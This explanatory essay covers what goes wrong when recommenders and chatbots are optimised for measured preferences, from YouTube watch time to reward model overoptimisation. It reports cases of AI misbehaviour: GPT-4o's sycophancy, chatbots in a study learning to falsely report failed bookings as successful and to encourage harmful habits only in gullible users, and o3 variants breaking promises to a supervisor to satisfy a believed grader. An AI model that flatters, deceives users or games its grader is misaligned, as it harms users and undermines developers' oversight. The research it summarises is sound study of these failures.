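In March 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. For position, the chance that the left-hand model wins becomes

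P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_left − r_right + b)))

where b is the advantage of being on the left, which Arena estimates from the votes along with the scores. If b were 0.2, the left-hand model would win 55% of the time against an equally good rival, and the formula would attribute the extra five points to its position.

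## What happens when the measured preference becomes the goal?

Correcting for position or selection bias gives a better estimate of what people would click or vote for, but it doesn't show whether more clicks or votes are worth having. A signal may track people's interests well while a company only records it. Once software is built to maximise that signal, the software also raises it in ways that help nobody. Recommender companies ran into this problem first, and chatbot developers did later.

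### From clicks to stars at YouTube

In 2011 YouTube's engineers set its recommender to maximise clicks. Views surged, but according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, users often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. A click showed only that the title and thumbnail had attracted the user. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommender, later gave the example of a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps getting videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms.

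In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, first in its suggestions and then, it announced, in search. Views immediately fell by 20%. In a post explaining the change, YouTube wrote that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It added that longer viewing created more chances to earn revenue.

Goodrow gave up part of that argument in a 2021 post for YouTube, where he conceded that people sometimes stay up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts everyone else's ratings, which is much the same job a reward model does.

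Outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives the star ratings. When Fortune (2019) reported on new quality measures at YouTube, the company would not say whether it had stopped using watch time, and the Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube also came to look beyond satisfaction. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Since 2019 YouTube has used the judgements of trained evaluators to demote such videos, regardless of how satisfied viewers are with them.

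### The bowl of crisps

People can watch more and gain less even when no title misleads them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, however, the user continues to the next one if the impulsive self wants more. The reflective self decides whether to continue only if the impulsive self doesn't.

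Suppose each item a user watches is worth 2 points to their reflective self until that self has had enough, and the same time could earn 1 point elsewhere. If there is a 10% chance of having had enough after each item, the reflective self wants ten items on average, for a net gain of 10 points. It loses a point on every item after that. If each item has probability p of hooking the impulsive self, the user watches p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average.

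| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items watched per visit | Gain to the reflective self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the reflective self 9 points worse off, so the user never opens the app. If a platform made its content steadily more compulsive, engagement would nearly double and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform changes only how compulsive its content is, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no gain.

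Longer visits can also mean that users benefit more. If better videos hold the reflective self's interest for 19 items instead of ten, visits again average 19 items, but the user gains 19 points instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by visit length. In practice, both changes may happen at once, so engagement and welfare may rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so it explains how things can go wrong even without pressure from advertisers. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, a value judgement that someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might reject.

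### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

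The table shows how answers about the ranked tweets differed from answers about the latest ones, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers about the latest tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
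| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred it. But when asked, users showed little preference either way, and they liked its choice of political tweets less than a plain list of the latest ones. Both lists depended on whom people followed, so the amount of anger can't simply reflect their choice of accounts.

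Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so the result might differ with a larger pool.

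The audit captured each list at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, up to three months later.

### Too much of a good score

Twitter's ranking could only choose among existing tweets. A language model writes its own answers, so training can search much more widely for answers that the reward model scores highly. If the search goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

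Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

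One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in the gold score is then

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of six answers would gain 0.74 points and the best of 148 would gain 1.00, but the best of 22,000 would gain only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, so the decline is more gradual.

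Luck explains only part of this. The highest score is partly an accident, as it is when a company enters 27 versions of a chatbot in the Arena. If a reward model's random errors are as large as the real differences between answers, only half of any apparent gain is real. But the real half would keep growing, so random errors can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must be involved. One likely cause is distribution shift, which gets worse as optimisation continues.

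More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model made training stop sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimization and similar methods. The trained models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

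A developer also needs to know how far it is safe to go with the data available. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the original model adds nothing and risks overoptimisation.

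The logarithm comes from assuming that the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve. Comparisons can at best identify the highest draw among the answers compared, and the highest of M draws grows only as the square root of log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises that maximum by about 41%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

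All three studies used another AI model as the judge, so the curve describes how one model's scores diverge from another's. People's judgements depend on the wording and order of the options, and might produce a different peak.

### Keeping people talking

Some companies have replaced annotators with users. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on the app's chat logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. The chatbot then generated four replies at a time and showed the one with the highest score. This and related methods made conversations up to 70% longer.

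In a 30-day test, the company compared three definitions of a good reply. The table shows the improvement over a chatbot without a reward model.

| What counted as a good reply | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user wrote back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user didn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests this is because continuing a chat can be an impulse, while opening the app again the next day is more of a decision. The explanation may also be simpler, since people probably ask for a different reply when the first one is nonsense, and a chatbot that produces less nonsense keeps more of its users.

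Retention is still a commercial measure. People also return to habits they regret, and nobody asked these users whether they were glad of the time they spent talking to a fictional character.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers trained a reward model to predict those hearts, which users gave to about one reply in 1,000. They had some reason to think hearts mattered, because a new user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of replies they gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher.

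They then trained three versions of a language model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements, but gave different weights to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
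| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version was cheerful and kept ending conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. The language model had learned to do this because replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Those hearts were presumably for the enjoyable chats that people end with a goodbye, not for the goodbye itself.

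Across ten earlier updates, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts, and training on that score did raise the number of hearts. But the link between hearts and good replies weakened. The researchers had checked that link on chatbots not trained to win hearts.

Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They kept the other two reward models to compensate, and considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. Even that version asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

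### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

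In this early assessment, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not the only suspected cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Users also aren't the only people who reward flattery, since paid annotators had tended to choose answers that agreed with the user.

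The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, in part by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable user results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

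### Working out what the grader wants

All of these failures can happen without the model knowing that anyone is scoring it. Training can make goodbyes more common, for example, without the model knowing why. More capable models can reason about the process that scores them, and may then pursue a high score even when they can see that their developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

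Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore set up cases where the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants another. They took a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through reinforcement learning and trained two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

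Each copy was then given a programming task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar trend in trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while its choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

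These versions had no safety training and were not the o3 that the public used, and the beliefs were artificial. But the experiment shows that the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A good result on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how such a model behaves when it thinks nobody is grading.

### Was the warning forgotten?

Alignment researchers had been writing about recommenders for years. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) used social media algorithms that maximise clicks as an example of machines pursuing the wrong objective. In 2021 Jonathan Stray, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues treated recommenders as an alignment problem that companies already had to solve. Hadfield-Menell later worked on hidden context in reward models. The research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley funded the Twitter audit.

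Chai's researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer, which is close to YouTube's reasoning in 2012. Han and colleagues discuss recommenders as an inspiration, because clicks and likes had shown that noisy signals can work on a huge scale. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention recommenders.

Meta had not entirely forgotten the risks of maximising engagement. It kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, compared several weights and published the side effects. Neither Meta nor OpenAI described training on time spent. Users deliberately choose to click a heart or a thumb, so developers may have seen these signals as a solution to the problems with engagement rather than another form of it. But both signals record how an answer feels in the moment, when flattery is most effective. Developers seem to have learned that maximising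 engagement is risky, but not that optimising any signal too hard can cause the same problems.

Developers also had good reasons to listen to users. Annotators follow the developer's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary people care about. Users know things that annotators have to guess, such as whether the code ran or whether the letter got a reply. A company that ignored users would be optimising for its own idea of a good answer and would be less likely to find out if that idea was wrong.

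### Surveys, delays and limits

Surveys like YouTube's collect considered opinions instead of inferring them from behaviour. Participants in the Mozilla Foundation's research described watching "guilty pleasures" that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. Surveys can reveal this preference when watch time can't. Still, the Twitter audit suggests that people's considered opinions may favour their own political side. And because few people answer the surveys, the company optimises a model's predictions of their answers, and that model can go wrong in the same way as any other reward model.

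Another option is to ask users later. A user might give flattering business advice a thumbs-up today but rate it differently after losing money on it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But waiting a month for feedback makes every experiment a month long, and many other things affect how someone feels by then. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

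Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize for the measured preference. They can stop training early or, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, set how far the model may move from the original according to how much data they have. To address the goodbyes in Meta's model, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a charming but useless reply gets no reward.

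Any such limit requires deciding where to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold judge to consult at every step. A company has no such judge, so it needs evidence that it hasn't used for training, such as the opinions of people who talk to the model at length. In April 2025, OpenAI heard doubts from such testers and released the model anyway. It has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts, even when the user tests look good.

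## Can learning from feedback change what people want?

Overoptimisation is a gap between measured and real preferences, so the idea assumes that real preferences exist and don't change. Nearly every model described so far assumes this too. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. If so, a survey question or a chatbot's reply can help create the preference that researchers then record.

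### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets with almost the same average winnings. One pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

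The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined that they owned a ticket to each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

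Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by suggesting that people attend to different things in the two tasks. When naming a price, people start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and don't lower it enough to allow for poor odds. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets, and they give more weight to the odds. Carelessness can't explain the results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student has one true order and sometimes reports it wrongly, but no rate of error matched what they found.

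The reversals continued when 14 students played for real money, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Such answers leave people open to exploitation. One student they interviewed had picked a safe bet over a long shot three times, but settled on prices of 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell this student the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for 400 and start again, 150 points richer. The researchers questioned 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this cycle of trades. Two refused, insisting that both answers were how they felt.

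Paul Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning people build them on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators do this too, especially when a question is ambiguous or involves values. *Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 study, reports that annotators did not notice when researchers secretly swapped their recorded preferences. Reward models trained on such unstable labels looked normal on standard tests.

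### Stable enough to predict purchases

Economists at first doubted the reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the reversals in experiments that used real payments and checked for confusion. The reversals remained.

Economists and marketers have a better reply. Their forecasts, like the one for E-ZPass, are often close to the actual results. Even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes the use of preferences as the basis of alignment, calls the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" in economics.

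These forecasts can work even if people have no preference until someone asks. A buyer who forms a preference the same way in the survey and in the shop is as predictable as one who already had it. That is a good reason to make a survey resemble the purchase, and it suggests that forecasts should work best for familiar decisions. A driver knows what queuing at a toll booth is like, but an annotator comparing two chatbot answers to a moral question may never have thought about that question before.

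The reply also depends on leaving people alone between the survey and the decision. But a recommender or a chatbot keeps responding to its users, and its developers keep training it on those interactions.

### An audience that is easier to predict

Suppose a news site has equal numbers of sports fans and other readers, and it correctly predicts 90% of the fans' clicks and 60% of the other readers' clicks. Its overall accuracy is 75%. Accuracy would rise to 90% if the other readers left or became sports fans, even if the site got no better at predicting either group.

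In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when training leads a program to change its users in ways that improve its results. Leike had also worked on the 2017 experiments with human comparisons. A program trained only to get its next prediction right isn't rewarded for changing its future users. But developers often train several copies and keep the most successful, and those copies may have succeeded by making their own users easier to predict.

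To test this, the researchers used a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a program trained to maximise only its current-round score should never cooperate. With ordinary training, the programs almost never did. When the researchers trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same, but the selection favoured programs that gave up points now to gain more later.

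They then simulated a news site on which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Selecting among 20 copies produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of reader was usually left. Moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy gained from changes it had caused, worked in the game but failed on the news site. Because Krueger and colleagues built the changes in readers into the simulation, it shows that training can exploit such changes but doesn't measure how easily real readers are influenced.

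### Penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies estimate such changes before launching a recommender. The method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then simulates how those users' tastes would develop under the new recommender and, for comparison, under random recommendations.

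The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. A third also planned ahead, but earned part of its reward for items that users would have liked with their original tastes or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

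| Tastes used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with the extra rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, but those users gained nothing as measured by their original tastes. The third recommender avoided most of this shift but achieved about 30% less engagement, a loss that a company competing for attention might not accept.

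These results all come from simulated users. Their choices followed McFadden's logit model, and their tastes drifted towards whatever the site could satisfy more easily. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulation, and wrote that its real extent "has yet to be measured".

### Have real tastes changed?

In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported laboratory experiments in which they showed people false predictions of how much they would like something, such as a television show. People's own ratings then moved towards the predictions. This shows that a recommender can influence what people say they like, at least for a few minutes.

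Field evidence is harder to interpret because platforms record behaviour, which can change while tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. Changes in what users saw suggested that the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and kept showing them different content, which could explain the lasting effect without any change in their interests.

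*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows. This design measures how recommendations affect viewing, but not whether they change tastes. To test that, Netflix would have to show every group the same recommendations afterward and see whether the groups still watched different things.

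Some evidence suggests otherwise. The Facebook and Instagram experiments, for example, found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. This is evidence against large, quick changes in one kind of attitude, but people may hold their tastes in music or news less firmly, and the experiments lasted only a few months, while people use these sites for years.

### Two users in a hundred

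A chatbot can try to persuade people as well as choose what they see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and mostly used the same model to play the users. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

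| Situation | What earned better ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
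| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first all the simulated users could be won over in these ways, which is unrealistic, particularly for people seeking support. The researchers therefore repeated that test with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when their descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

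Targeting like this is hard to detect. If a tester reads the chatbot's conversations with 100 typical users, only about two will contain the problem. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking test, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but led it to discourage people from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

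Williams and colleagues did not run their tests on real users, because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be expensive and could harm people. They point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, since a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. Training on users' ratings removes that protection, and a separate reward model for each user would make targeting even easier.

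### What happens with real users

Real conversations contain some of the same incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at chats that might disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Chats with moderate or severe risk of this had a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than chats in general. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky conversation.

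Experiments can test cause and effect more directly. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that people who discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore reinforce answers that change people's intentions. The experiments don't show how long the change lasted.

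*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who had noticed the flattery now used the chatbot only for practical tasks. But one person said they accepted it "out of loneliness". If that is common, the people most affected by flattery may also be the least likely to stop using the chatbot.

Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in people's judgements can teach a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study had found sycophancy before any training on feedback, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's untuned models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points to the example answers that developers use before they collect comparisons.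 If those answers contribute to sycophancy, better feedback alone won't eliminate it.

### Which Alice should the assistant obey?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food because she has health problems, but later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that most methods avoid the question by assuming a single objective whose authority never changes.

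The choice matters most when the system can cause the change. In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. Suppose a day of seeing them is worth −100 points by his original preferences and +100 by his preferences as a believer, and a day of seeing none is worth 0 by either. If the first day converts Bob, three days of conspiracy theories are worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. If each day counts according to his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.

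Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Those at each moment | Changing people pays if they become easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | What people wanted before the change counts for nothing |
| Those at the start | People may be unable to change their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them do better than that |
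| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often there is almost nothing the system may do |
| Those at this moment, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that somebody has identified as correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| All of them, acting only if none would object | Doing nothing is often the only option |

The usual form of RLHF is closest to the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If reading an answer persuades them that it is good when it isn't, they rate it as highly as a good answer.

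Sticking to a person's original preferences can also fail, as a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. The system benefits from converting Bob only if it looks at least three days ahead, but it benefits from clickbait only if it ignores the trust it will lose later.

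Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count.

### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good doctor or teacher does, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A chatbot's role is that of an assistant. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, consider their deeper values as well as their latest request, and refuse to harm others. It could remind Alice of her earlier instruction without blocking the order or talking her out of her concern for her health.

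The proposal also covers choices that a single score handles badly. Someone might have to choose between risking poverty in a democratic country and living securely in one without political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary would settle the choice if they were indifferent, and here it does not. A reward model has to rank the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help the person understand the choice and leave the decision to them. They accept reward models for narrower tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

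This partly redescribes what developers already do. The contractors who trained Hopper followed written priorities, and InstructGPT's annotators tried to judge what would help someone else, so their answers were evidence about a standard rather than about their own desires. On this view, annotators' personal tastes are sometimes a source of error, and a developer who wants to represent those tastes should say so and collect different data.

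Agreeing on the standards may be as hard as combining preferences. People disagree about whether a good assistant should help with a legal but risky plan, and any procedure for settling the disagreement needs rules about whose view counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide what the standards should be. The standards can also conflict, since an honest answer may be unhelpful and a helpful one may be harmful. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that training on preferences doesn't teach models to reason about such conflicts, and that attackers can exploit the conflicts.

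Another risk is paternalism. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their combined preferences, and be accurate even when people would rather be flattered. Its justification is that people want this when they reflect on it. But that is also a claim about preferences, and a company could use it to overrule its users without checking whether they agree.

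The most practical difficulty is training the model. If annotators judge which of two answers a good assistant would give, the order and wording can affect their choice, and a persuasive answer can mislead them. The standard also requires an assistant to let people's values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. To apply it to Bob, someone must first decide which changes are acceptable, a question Carroll and colleagues could not settle.
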